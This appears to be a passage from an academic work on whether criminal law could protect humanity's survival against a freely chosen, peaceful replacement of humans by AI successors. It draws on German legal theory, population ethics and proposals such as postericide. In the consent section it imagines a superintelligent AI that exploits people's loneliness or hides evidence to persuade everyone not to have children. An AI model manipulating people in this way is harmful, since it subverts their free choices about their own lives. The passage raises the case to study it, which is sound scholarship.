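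Future people need clean water and a tolerable climate only if they are born. The state needs citizens, but for Roxin it exists to serve them, so it has no separate claim to continue once the last citizen has died. His definition of a legal good therefore protects the survival of the species only as a means to something else. Atadjanov's argument that humanness is a legal good starts from the same definition and has the same limit.

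Anastasopoulou's rule that damage to a collective good always endangers individuals makes the result clearer. An attack that threatened to wipe out humanity would meet this condition. The peaceful extinction in the childless case would not, because there would be nobody left to be in danger. A dualist, who treats collective goods as values in their own right, could drop the rule for this good. But she would then be defending a good that benefits no individual after the last person dies, which goes further than dualists usually do.

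The crime of genocide seems to offer a basis for treating the human species as a victim. The German criminal lawyer Kai Ambos thinks "humanity" is too inclusive to be a legal good until somebody makes it more concrete, and he regards the existence of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as one concrete form of it. If the law protects the existence of each people, it might seem arbitrary not to protect the existence of all of them together. But Ambos describes the good at stake in genocide as the unimpeded co-existence of cultures, which is violated only when somebody impedes it. A small people may disappear without any genocide if its members all marry outsiders and raise their children in another language.

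### Future generations and cloning in German law

German lawyers have argued for decades about whether criminal law may protect people who do not exist yet. Winfried Hassemer, a leading supporter of the personal theory, accepted criminal laws against harming the environment only because people need the environment to live and stay healthy. Günter Stratenwerth, who taught criminal law in Basel, thought this approach hopeless for dangers that might take generations to appear. In a 1993 article he argued that legislators should be able to protect the conditions of life as such, without tracing every prohibition back to individual interests.

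Stratenwerth's position would be the best starting point in German theory for a crime against the human species. But he was writing about environmental damage and similar risks, which matter partly because later people would suffer from them, so his argument would have to be extended to cover a future without people.

Since 1994, the German constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life "in responsibility for future generations". In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court relied partly on this clause when it found the country's climate law inadequate. The judges held that unborn people and future generations have no enforceable fundamental rights, but that the state must still protect the foundations of life. The complaints succeeded because the law left too much of the burden until after 2030, when the younger complainants would still be alive and face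 severe restrictions on their freedom.

If a species offence had no victim, it would need to rest on a duty without a corresponding right. The constitutional duty is of this kind, but it is a duty to leave a habitable country to any future generations, not to ensure that they exist.

The German ban on cloning also centres on a person. The Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, punishes cloning with up to five years in prison, compared with thirty under the French offence. The government justified the ban on the grounds of the dignity of the future human being, whose genes someone else would have deliberately assigned. Kersten organises the case for a ban under four headings: provision for future people, human dignity, integrity and equality. He gives by far the most space to the first two, and has no heading for the survival of the species.

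Some German lawyers speak of the dignity of the species, or *Gattungswürde*. They can cite a 1992 decision in which the Constitutional Court said that human dignity includes the dignity of the human being "als Gattungswesen", as a member of the species. The case was about *The Evil Dead*, a zombie film that the authorities had seized under a law against glorifying violence. The judges added that everyone has this dignity, whatever their characteristics or achievements, so they were describing something that individuals have because they belong to the species, not something that the species itself has. They also held that a criminal law about cruelty to "human beings" could not cover violence against creatures that merely resembled them.

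If dignity belonged to the species, it could threaten individuals. In 1981 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that peep shows violated the dignity of the women who performed in them, even though the women had consented. The court reasoned that dignity was an objective value that they could not waive. A court that applied this reasoning to the species might rule that a couple's decision about children was not entirely their own.

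### Feinberg on harmless wrongdoing

In *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), Feinberg asked whether a state may punish wrongs that injure nobody. He separated evils that give someone a grievance, such as theft, from evils that do not. He called the second kind "free-floating evils" when they also do not affect anybody's welfare.

Feinberg did not deny that free-floating evils exist, but he objected to using them as grounds for punishment, because prison makes an actual person suffer and that person can reasonably ask for whose sake. If the evil is free-floating, public officials cannot point to anyone. He conceded that such an evil might give legislators some reason to act, but he thought this reason would hardly ever be strong enough to outweigh a person's liberty.

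Feinberg was more troubled by cases that the British philosopher Derek Parfit had described. In one, a woman conceives a child now, knowing it will have a serious disability, although she could conceive a healthy child if she waited a few months. If the child's life is worth living, it has no grievance, because it would not exist if she had waited. But this evil affects somebody's welfare, and Feinberg thought a liberal might have to make an exception for it.

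The exception could apply to some altered descendants. If their designers made them prone to depression when they could have created happier people, the descendants would be worse off than the people who might have lived instead, even if no one had a complaint. The exception would not apply to descendants who flourished, or to the childless case, in which nobody is unhappy. If the end of humanity by choice is an evil, it is about as free-floating as an evil can be. It might also be an enormous one, far larger than Feinberg's other examples, which included breaches of taboo and wicked thoughts that nobody acts on. His presumption in favour of liberty leaves open the possibility that an evil of that size could outweigh it.

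Legal moralists reject the presumption. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore, for example, thinks any serious moral wrong gives the state a reason to punish, whether or not it harms anyone. On that view the species would not need to be a victim, but a prosecutor would still need to show that deciding not to have children is morally wrong.

### Animals, corpses and rare birds

Legislators have long punished some acts that injure no living human being. The German Criminal Code of 1871 made it an offence to torment an animal, but only in public or in a way that caused annoyance. The offence protected the feelings of passers-by. A law of 1933 removed that condition, and German law has since protected animals for their own sake.

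The change was possible because a horse can suffer, so lawyers who disliked the old rule could point to an existing victim. Roxin's definition mentions only what human individuals and their state need, so it has to be broadened to include the horse. But a horse is like a person in having a life that can go badly, whereas the human species has no such life apart from the lives of its members.

Desecrating a corpse is a closer comparison. The body feels nothing, and the offence applies even if the dead person had no relatives. One explanation is that the person had an interest, while alive, in what would happen to their body. Another is that the offence protects other people's respect for the dead, and their confidence that strangers will treat their bodies decently after death. Both explanations involve someone who lives or has lived. They would give the last generation good reason to respect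 its ancestors' graves, but they have little bearing on whether it should have descendants.

Laws on endangered species come closest, because they protect lineages. In the United States, a hunter who knowingly shoots a whooping crane can go to prison for up to a year, but he may lawfully shoot a duck of a common species in season, even though the crane suffers no more than the duck. Congress gave its reasons in the Endangered Species Act of 1973, finding that threatened species have aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value "to the Nation and its people".

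So a state can make the survival of a species a protected interest without treating the species as a victim. But the reasons Congress gave do not transfer easily to *Homo sapiens*. People lose something when cranes die out, but if humans died out, no people would be left to suffer the loss, and other animals would probably be better off in many places. One could still argue that the human species has value in itself, as many conservationists say of cranes, but Congress did not have to decide whether cranes have such value in order to protect them.

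### Duff on public wrongs

Duff explains what makes crime public without requiring a victim or a legal good. In his view, a state may in principle criminalise a wrong that violates its civil order, meaning the values by which the political community defines itself and what its citizens owe one another as members. Perjury and tax evasion are public wrongs in this sense. Duff insists that criminal law does not exist to enforce the moral law, so even a serious wrong may fall outside what the state may criminalise.

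This could allow for a species offence in a single country. The preamble to the US Constitution says that the people established it to secure liberty for "ourselves and our Posterity". A political community that saw itself this way could hold that its members have a duty to one another to help keep it going, much as they owe taxes. An official who secretly put a contraceptive in the water supply would then violate the civil order as well as the bodies of the people who drank it. But this argument works only if citizens have such a duty, and a sentence in a preamble does not establish that they do. A duty to have children would also be far more demanding than a tax.

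Romania shows what enforcing such a duty can involve. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions to raise the birth rate, and contraceptives became very hard to get. It later taxed childless adults and sent doctors into workplaces to check women for pregnancies. Ceaușescu reportedly called people who avoided having children deserters. Around ten thousand women died after unsafe abortions before the country's new leaders repealed the ban in December 1989. Romania was in no danger of dying out. A government that faced real extinction would have a better argument, but it would still have to enforce the duty by controlling women's bodies.

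Duff doubts that humanity has a civil order that a crime could violate, which makes his account hard to apply to humanity as a whole. His idea that an international court substitutes for a national one makes sense when a dictator murders his own citizens. But no country has a better claim than another to hear a case about an attack on the human species, so the international court would have no national court to replace. It would have to speak for humanity directly, which Duff doubts it can do.

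### When a species offence would be legitimate

A supporter of the personal theory could accept an offence of endangering the species if it punished people for putting actual or future human beings at risk, for example by releasing a deadly virus. The reference to the species would indicate how many lives were at stake and could justify a longer sentence, but it would not add a separate protected interest. Such a law would not cover the childless case.

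A dualist could go further, but she would have to show that survival is a collective good that people share and no individual may give away, and that milder measures would not be enough to protect it. Nobody would be left to prosecute the completed crime, so the offence would have to be one of endangerment. German law offers two models. Concrete endangerment requires a danger so acute that only chance decides whether the damage occurs. Abstract endangerment requires only that the conduct is generally very hazardous. Waiting until only chance decides whether the species survives would be reckless, so she would probably prefer the abstract kind, which liberal critics already think legislators use too often.

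On Feinberg's principles, a legislator could justify punishing a harmless end of humanity only if the evil were exceptionally grave and the restriction burdened people very little. A ban on advertising for voluntary extinction might come close, although it would restrict speech. A duty to reproduce would not, because the people it burdened would have a very strong grievance of their own. For Duff, the offence would need a political community whose members had in fact accepted humanity's continuity as something they owe one another.

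If states made humankind itself the legal victim, they would have to appoint a representative and decide whether that representative could consent on its behalf. If so, the representative could approve the childless case after a worldwide vote, and there would be no crime. If not, all living people together could not release themselves from a duty owed to humankind, even though they would be the only humans currently in existence.

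## Is anyone wronged if humanity ends by free choice?

Many people find it disturbing to imagine everyone freely choosing not to have children, even though they cannot name anyone who would suffer. Philosophers have argued about versions of this case since the nineteenth century, usually without supposing that AI would replace humanity. Some think the unease is only a matter of taste, while others think it reflects a real loss without a victim. Such a choice might also never be as free as the case supposes.

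### How a victim can be missing

A couple who decide against having children do not deprive anyone of a life. They could have conceived any of an enormous number of different children, but none of those children exists. If everyone alive makes the same decision, there is still nobody who has been deprived of a life.

The altered-descendants case raises the non-identity problem instead, since the people who could complain exist only because of the act. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this problem applies to government policy as well as to the choices of individual couples. Suppose a government can conserve its country's natural resources or use them up quickly. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards, though still worth living. The policy also affects which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they conceive. A child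 conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child. These differences spread until, after a few generations, nobody in the country would have existed under the other policy. Parfit asked how many of his readers could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented the railway.

A woman living in the depleted country 250 years later therefore can't say that the policy made her worse off, because without it she would never have existed. Parfit still thought the policy was objectionable. He suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. That principle would support the exception Feinberg considered for needlessly unhappy descendants, but it doesn't apply to the childless case, because it only compares populations of equal size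 and in that case one population is empty.

Some philosophers have hoped that contractualism could show that someone is wronged in such cases. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We can judge how a principle would treat future people without knowing who they will be. The government that used up the resources might then have wronged the woman by violating a principle that protects people in her position. Corey Katz agrees that contractualists can ignore identities when they decide what is permissible, but denies that this gives the woman a complaint of her own. On his view, whether someone has wronged her depends on the reasons she actually has, as a person who exists because of the act. If Katz is right, contractualism can explain why an act is impermissible without showing that it wronged a particular person.

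### Going extinct and being extinct

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but they disagree about whether the state itself would be bad.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. The killing case would then be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would kill the most people, and there would be nothing bad about the childless case. Torres accepts this position with some qualifications. On further-loss views, being extinct would also be bad, because the world would lose future happiness, or science, or the memory of everyone who had lived. Parfit, who held a further-loss view, compared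 peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought that killing the last one per cent would make a far greater difference than killing the other 99.

People with pro-extinction views think it would be better if no humans existed, usually because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Very few want anybody killed. The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts only an extinction in which people stop having children, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the motto "May we live long and die out".

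Torres's classification mainly sorts views about what is good or bad, which leaves room for disagreement about what is wrong. Someone could regard an empty world as a terrible loss and still think each childless couple was within its rights. The classification also depends on what "human" means. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so by his definition humanity would survive even in the killing case if the remaining AI systems were intelligent.

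### Making people happy and making happy people

The best-known argument that nobody is wronged in the childless case comes from Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Critics had objected that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that a utilitarian should ask whose happiness an act would increase. A birth may make the parents happier, but it cannot make the child happier than she was before, because she did not exist.

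He illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does go up, but only because the Martians now count as Fervians, and no existing Fervian is any happier.

Narveson thought that a duty to make people happy would work like the duty to keep promises. Someone who breaks a promise fails the person she made it to, but she has no duty to make promises just so that she can keep them. Similarly, he thought people have no duty to create a happy child for the child's sake. They can have a duty not to create a child they know will be miserable, because that child would be a real person whose misery they could have prevented. He concluded that the existence of a human race "as such" had no moral point, at least on utilitarian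 grounds, and he considered a preference for a universe with human beings in it a matter of taste. He later gave up utilitarianism, but when he looked back on his work on population, he still described its theme as making people happy rather than making happy people.

If the misery of some people in each generation counts against having another, and everyone else's happiness never counts in favour, it seems that this position requires people to stop having children, when Narveson meant only that they may. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on his earlier argument that this is a misunderstanding. Calling happy lives neutral can mean that there is no fact about whether adding one makes the world better or worse, rather than that each counts as zero. A future with both happy and miserable lives then need not be worse than an empty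 one. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, also defends a position between wanting extinction and dreading it. She holds that extinction makes things neither better nor worse if all else is equal, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who ever lives.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar verdict on contractualist grounds in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considered four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. A contractualist can count only reasons that some person could give on her own behalf, so Finneron-Burns accepted only the last two. She concluded that if extinction involved no involuntary harm of either kind, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that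 allowed it.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think that other philosophers dismissed possible people too quickly. They rely on a late paper in which Parfit argued that existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing, because only "better" requires a comparison. Possible people might then have a claim to be brought into existence, though it would be weaker than existing people's claim to be helped.

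Parfit's distinction is plausible, and most people would say that their lives have been good for them. The idea that someone could have a claim to be brought into existence is much stranger. Everyone who could make that claim already exists, and if people decide not to create someone, there is nobody whose claim they have refused. It may be good when a happy person comes into existence, even if nobody was entitled to it.

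### Sidgwick's "greatest of conceivable crimes"

Sidgwick took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907; first published 1874), calling a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". Writers who quote this often leave out the last six words. Sidgwick was discussing whether an act is wrong if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it, and his example was celibacy. He did not conclude that a celibate person commits even part of a crime. He saw no danger that too few other people would have children, so he thought common sense was right to leave each person free to choose.

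Sidgwick judged a population by multiplying the number of people by their average happiness. On that basis, universal childlessness reduces all future human happiness to zero, which explains why he called it a crime. The crime would have no victim in the usual sense, because nobody experiences the total. Narveson would say that Sidgwick had made the same mistake as the king of Fervia. But Narveson's position conflicts with a preference that many people share. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked his readers to compare a universe of one million happy beings with another of two million, all equally happy, and admitted that he could not help preferring the larger. That preference is not obviously a mere matter of taste.

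Sidgwick said the refusal would be a crime on the common assumption that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If happier creatures could take our place, the argument might go the other way.

### A future of AI successors in numbers

An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that one number can measure how well a whole life goes, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The 8 billion people now alive can choose between two futures. In Keep, they have 10 billion descendants, and everybody's welfare is 80. In Replace, they have no children, and their own welfare rises to 82, perhaps because machines do all the unpleasant work. They leave behind 100 billion AI successors, each with welfare *w*. The totals below are in billions.

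| | People now alive | Later people | AI successors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 8 × 80 = 640 | 10 × 80 = 800 | none | 1,440 |
| Replace | 8 × 82 = 656 | none | 100 × *w* | 656 + 100*w* |

Everyone now living is two points better off in Replace. The later people of Keep never exist in Replace, so on a person-affecting view they have no complaint. The AI successors resemble the Martians in Narveson's example, whose happiness makes no Fervian happier. For Narveson, the successors' welfare would matter only if it fell below zero, because people could then have prevented suffering by not creating them. Otherwise the gain to living people is enough to favour Replace.

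Sidgwick would prefer the larger total. Under Replace, 100 billion successors would make up the shortfall of 784 (1,440 minus 656) if *w* exceeded 7.84, which is less than a tenth of what each human life contains. If the successors felt nothing, they would add nothing to the total, and Sidgwick could condemn Replace as strongly as he condemned universal childlessness.

Someone who dislikes adding up many meagre lives could compare averages instead. The average in Keep is 80, and Replace beats it only if *w* is above 79.84, so this just raises the standard the successors have to meet. If *w* is 90, Replace has a higher total and a higher average, and it is better for every person alive. Anyone who still prefers Keep must doubt that the numbers are realistic, object to how people came to choose Replace, or think that humanity's continuation has a value these measures leave out.

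### Scheffler on what the living value

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler would probably begin by doubting the 82. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he considered the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expected people to lose interest in much of what they had cared about. The clearest example is a researcher seeking a cure for cancer that is probably decades away, but he thought people writing novels or trying to improve their schools would also be affected. He concluded that what people value in their own lives depends, more than they realise, on their confidence that others will live after them.

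He also argued that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People who love singing, family celebrations, or their friends' jokes have a reason to mind if all such things are about to disappear. This reason belongs to people who exist, so even someone who rejects claims on behalf of possible people can accept it.

The philosopher Susan Wolf, whose comments appear in the same book, was less sure that despair would be the right response. People who knew they were the last might still find good reasons to look after each other, and even to keep making music. The infertile people in the novel also differ from the people in the childless case because they did not choose to have no children. Those who do choose this presumably either mind the end less or think something else matters more. Scheffler could answer that they may be mistaken about what they have reason to value, just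 as someone can be wrong not to care about her own health.

Another difficulty, which Scheffler acknowledged, is that most people know humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, and they stay interested in their work anyway. Perhaps people need humanity to last a long time, but not forever. It is then hard to say when a generation could reasonably think that humanity had lasted long enough.

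It's also unclear whether Scheffler's argument requires the later people to be human. A composer who wants her music heard in 2200 might be satisfied with AI listeners if they could enjoy it, but someone who wants her grandmother's recipes to stay in the family probably wouldn't be satisfied with AI cooks. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, suggests explaining the second attitude with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe which species reasons and makes art, but it can still matter to us that humans do, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. She concludes that the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than extinction.

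Keep needs a value that applies specifically to humans, and this one does. But if the value depends on people caring about their own kind, it weakens as they stop caring, and in the childless case some may already have stopped. Finneron-Burns's two papers are broadly consistent if the loss of humanity matters to us but causing it by free choice wrongs nobody.

### Frick on the final value of humanity

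A value that did not depend on anyone's attitude would be more robust. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He points to human language, moral sense, art, science and awareness of history. The proper response to something with final value is to cherish it and try to sustain it.

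Frick contrasts this with the utilitarian reason for survival, that more happy people will live. If that were the only reason, it would not matter whether many trillions of people lived all at once and then died out or the same number lived one generation after another. But most people who want humanity to survive want it to have a long history. Frick's account fits that wish without requiring people to have as many children as possible, because people can cherish something without being committed to producing more of it.

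Finneron-Burns objects that this works for humans but not for humanity. People can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without carving more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. If Frick means that individual humans have final value, respecting that value doesn't require any new humans, even if humanity dies out as a result. If he means that humanity has final value, respecting that value requires some new people, and he has to explain how many.

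Her objection shows that Frick has to be talking about the whole, but it does not refute him. A forester can know that the trees need replacing without knowing exactly how many trees make a forest. A more serious problem is that AI systems might one day have all the capacities Frick lists, so his account might not count against Replace. Frick could borrow an idea from G. A. Cohen, whom he cites. Cohen thought people have reason to preserve a particular valuable thing even if they could exchange it for something somewhat better, as a library might refuse to trade a medieval manuscript for two more beautiful ones. This would explain a preference for Keep, but it also suggests a limit, because Cohen did not think this reason always outweighs the gains from an exchange.

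James Fanciullo argues in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* that views which give humanity such an additional value will inevitably run into conflicts. The numerical example shows how severe a conflict with welfare could become. If *w* is 50, the total in Replace is 5,656, so human continuation would need an additional value of more than 4,216 to make Keep better. That is almost three times the welfare of everyone in Keep. The same value can be applied to two futures without AI systems. In one, 8 billion people have a welfare of 82 each and have no children. In the other, humanity continues, but all 18 billion people have a welfare of 1. If continuation is worth more than 4,216, the second future is far better, although every life in it is barely worth living.

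Frick can avoid that result, since he says humanity's value gives us reason to want it to survive in a flourishing state, not a grim one. He could also deny that humanity's final value can be added to people's welfare. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it harder to say how much people should give up to keep humanity going.

In "Unfinished Business", Jonathan Knutzen proposed instead that further cultural progress would make human history more meaningful, and that early extinction would prevent this. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* replies that if the meaning of a history is like the meaning of a life, our reasons for preventing extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gave. The comparison with individual lives is also a poor basis for a duty. A scientist who retires at sixty with her best theory unfinished may have made her life less meaningful, but it would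 be odd to say she had wronged anyone.

If humanity has final value, people have a reason not to let it end, and those who ignore that reason may be acting badly. But they wrong no person, so whether the state may punish them depends on whether it may punish victimless wrongs.

### What people would have to consent to

All these arguments assume that people in the childless case really choose. A patient's consent to surgery is valid only if she understands what the surgeon will do, nobody has deceived or pressured her, and she was able to refuse. Consent to extinction would have to meet at least these conditions, and it is harder to obtain because so few people would think of their decision as a choice about extinction. A woman who decides that one child is enough for her family has not agreed to the end of the species, even if everyone doing the same for long enough would bring it about.

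That may not matter if the only question is whether someone has violated her rights, since she has exercised control over her own body. It matters more if her consent is supposed to release everyone from a duty to continue humanity, because people cannot waive something they have never considered.

Manipulation would undermine even her consent about her own family. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that persuades everyone that it is wrong to have children, so that humanity fades away over 120 years. If the AI gave good arguments and people were free to reject them, those who hold equivalence views would have no objection. If it exploited people's loneliness or hid evidence, it would have interfered with billions of decisions, and every person it misled would have a complaint, even if their lives were long and pleasant. They would be like people sterilised by deception, except that they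 could still reproduce.

Many cases would fall between argument and deceit. Suppose a company sells artificial companions that are always patient and ask nothing in return. It tells no lies, and its customers are delighted, but they gradually stop looking for human partners. Some of them might have wanted children if they had met someone. The company did not force them into this, but they did not consider the end of humanity and accept it either. A fair test might be whether the company designed the product to weaken its customers' wish for a family, and whether the customers would still approve of that effect once they knew about it.

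Economic pressure can also make a choice less free. In a survey of fourteen countries that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025, 39 per cent of respondents said that a lack of money had limited, or would limit, the number of children they had. A population that shrinks because people can't afford homes partly fits the dispossession case, even if no official forbids births. So a low birth rate alone doesn't prove that people chose to have few children.

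### People who still want children

A majority could not consent on everyone's behalf. If 99 per cent of people voted to end humanity and then prevented the others from having children, some 80 million people would be victims in the ordinary sense. If the majority left them alone, humanity would continue through the children of the remaining one per cent.

Even a small group that kept having children could repopulate the world. The Amish, a Christian community known for large families, have about 400,000 members in North America and double in number roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would pass 8 billion in under three centuries. They would presumably run out of land or change their habits long before then, but the example shows that voluntary childlessness could end humanity only if practically everyone chose it, including people whose religion tells them to have children, and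 kept choosing it for decades. Such near-unanimity would be a good reason to suspect manipulation or coercion.

The difficult case is a group that still wants children but is too small to keep the species going. Estimates of the smallest population that could last range from about 150 people to 40,000. Suppose that only a hundred people, scattered over several continents, still want children. Nobody stops them, but their children will grow up with few playmates and may never find partners. The rest of humanity did not owe these people other families to live among, because such a duty would give the hundred a claim over other women's bodies. But it may owe them help, such as the cost of moving to one place, a school and a hospital. It should also leave them enough land and water to support their descendants, if there are any. If everyone else signed the whole world over to AI systems, those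 hundred people would be among those dispossessed.

The averages in the example could easily hide them. If the welfare of a million people in Replace fell to 40 because they badly wanted families and could not have them, the average would drop only from 82 to about 81.995. A contractualist would consider each person's loss separately. Finneron-Burns's test is whether any single person could reasonably reject the arrangement, and each of those million people might be able to.

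### The last generation

Even if everybody agreed, the decision would be hard on the last people alive. If all births stopped tomorrow, the youngest people would be fifty in fifty years, and hardly any woman could become pregnant without stored eggs or embryos. In eighty years, nobody would be young enough to nurse the rest. Benatar considers it a harm to bring anybody into existence, but he thinks the final generations might suffer so much that it could be permissible to have some children to make the decline more gradual.

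Narveson made a similar exception. He thought a state could perhaps require people to have children, and punish those who refused, if the population would suffer unless it grew. He expected such situations to be very rare, but without capable machines the childless case would produce one within a lifetime. A theory that seemed to leave everyone free could then support compulsory childbirth. Capable machines would remove most of that problem, leaving a psychological burden. Finneron-Burns counts psychological trauma as a legitimate reason against extinction, so the last people would have to accept that burden willingly too.

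Babies born in the last year before births stopped would have no say in the decision, yet they would be the last people able to reverse it. At twenty-five they could still have children, but they would have to raise them in a world that had closed its maternity wards and schools. They might reasonably decide against it, but their decision would be much less free than the one their parents made with every ordinary choice available. Their parents' generation would have a duty to keep having children practicable for them by maintaining clinics and schools that it did not intend to use.

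A slow decline would be fairer, because every generation could look at its own circumstances and change course. If each generation were half the size of the one before, 8 billion people would become about 8,000 in twenty generations, or roughly six hundred years. But each person would bear very little responsibility for the outcome. Humanity could end without anyone deciding that it should, and the last people might feel that their ancestors had left them with little choice.

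### Debts to the dead

Feinberg came to accept that the dead can be victims, and they may have a stronger complaint than that their hopes were disappointed. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argued that earlier generations made great sacrifices for humanity's future, and that we would wrong them if we allowed those sacrifices to come to nothing. On this view, the victims are people who actually lived, so the argument doesn't depend on any claim about possible people.

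In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replied that realising the benefits of a sacrifice can mean different things. For example, a health worker might have died during the campaign against smallpox. Since the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, billions of people have lived without it. If it is enough that people have enjoyed the benefit, her sacrifice was worthwhile whatever happens next. If the benefit has to continue for as long as it possibly could, the last generation would let her down, but almost any other end of humanity would also cut the benefit short. The argument works best for sacrifices that have not yet helped anybody, such as a donation to a project that will take two hundred years. The last generation might owe it to the donor to finish the work, or to have AI systems finish it.

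Even if the living owe a debt to the dead, they may not be obliged to repay it by having children. Many of those who made sacrifices did so for particular people or groups, such as their own children or their country, rather than for humanity. The dead also wanted different things. Margaret Sanger, for example, spent thirty days in jail in 1917 for running a birth control clinic in Brooklyn. A generation that freely chose to have no children would be using the freedom she fought for, though she probably did not expect everyone to make that choice at once.

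## Would a new crime of endangering or destroying humanity cover peaceful replacement?

The Allies signed the Nuremberg Charter on 8 August 1945, two days after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. They had in mind governments that murder part of a population. By the early 1960s, a war between two governments could have harmed people in every country, and diplomats, and later philosophers, began to propose crimes to cover a danger of that size. They were worried about wars and disasters, and hardly at all about people who freely choose to have no children and leave the world to AI systems. But a legal definition can cover more than the problem that prompted it, so this section checks each proposal against the childless case.

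### Nuclear weapons and crimes against mankind

In November 1961, the UN General Assembly declared that any state using nuclear weapons would be committing "a crime against mankind and civilization". It reasoned that nuclear war would be directed against mankind in general as well as the enemy, because peoples who had no part in it would also suffer. On this reasoning, "mankind" means the people now alive, most of them bystanders. A month earlier, the Assembly had also held states responsible for actions that might harm future generations by increasing fallout. But those generations would be born and could fall ill, while in the childless case there would be no future generations to harm.

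"Civilization" is a more interesting thing to protect, since it could in principle end without anybody being killed. But the Assembly did not explain the word, and protecting civilization would not clearly help someone who objects to AI succession, because one could argue that civilization had survived if AI systems kept the universities and concert halls open.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Prevention of Nuclear Catastrophe* (1981), which passed by 82 votes to 19 with 41 abstentions, proclaimed that states and statesmen who used nuclear weapons first would be committing "the gravest crime against humanity", and that nothing could ever justify their decision. It did not apply this label to retaliation, although a retaliatory strike could kill just as many people and might be the one that caused human extinction. Perhaps the Assembly thought that preventing a first strike would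 also prevent retaliation. Still, if its main concern had been the survival of the species, one would expect it to have condemned both strikes equally.

Neither text creates a crime that a court could try, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters. In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice noted that many states had voted against such resolutions or abstained, so the resolutions did not prove that states accepted a ban as law. The court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful when a state's own survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons and requires its parties to back the ban with criminal penalties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

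These texts condemn the use of a weapon and protect the people it would kill or injure, now or later, but nobody uses a weapon in the childless case.

### McKinnon's crime of postericide

In 2017, McKinnon proposed a broader offence, postericide, which she defined as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She wanted states to add it to international criminal law.

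McKinnon judges whether humanity is near extinction by looking for what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that will end the species if it continues. The process might kill people in succession or lead to a single event that kills everyone. The number of people left and the time remaining are not enough on their own to show that extinction is near. A tiny population could be safe if, for instance, a benign AI system managed its reproduction, and eight billion people could be a day from extinction if a physics experiment were about to create a black hole. The offence covers any type of conduct that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse.

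One of McKinnon's examples involves a fossil fuel company that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments plan to cut their emissions in the meantime, but they do so slowly. Fifty years later, a financial crash destroys the company and the spraying stops. Without the particles to mask it, global warming quickly climbs to seven degrees or more, up from about four when the spraying began. Nobody in this example wants to endanger humanity, but some of those involved may have been reckless, meaning that they knowingly imposed an unacceptable danger on others. McKinnon leaves open who they would be. Her offence covers recklessness, which the Rome Statute's general rule on intent normally excludes.

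McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit is guilty even if he gets home without hitting another car. Many countries punish this kind of abstract endangerment, but she acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment.

The comparison is imperfect because legislators can set an alcohol limit by studying thousands of crashes, but there have been no human extinctions to study. McKinnon's answer comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that people may ignore exact probabilities when three conditions hold. The possible loss must be massive, the cost of prevention must not be excessive, and the loss must be significantly likely, because people understand how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up. This test works fairly well for greenhouse gases, but McKinnon places AI, along with nanotechnology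 and synthetic biology, among the dangers that were much less understood when she wrote. A prosecutor who charged a reckless AI developer would need good evidence of how the system could have brought humanity close to extinction, and would probably have to rely on disputed forecasts.

### Why postericide protects human security

McKinnon wants to base an offence of bringing humanity close to extinction on the kinds of damage that international criminal law already recognises. She considers several arguments for punishment that appeal to how terrible extinction itself would be, including Parfit's appeal to lost progress and Scheffler's claim about what living people value. She allows that some may be true but relies on none of them, because she doubts that the moral ideals behind this law extend to the loss of future knowledge or of something valuable for its own sake.

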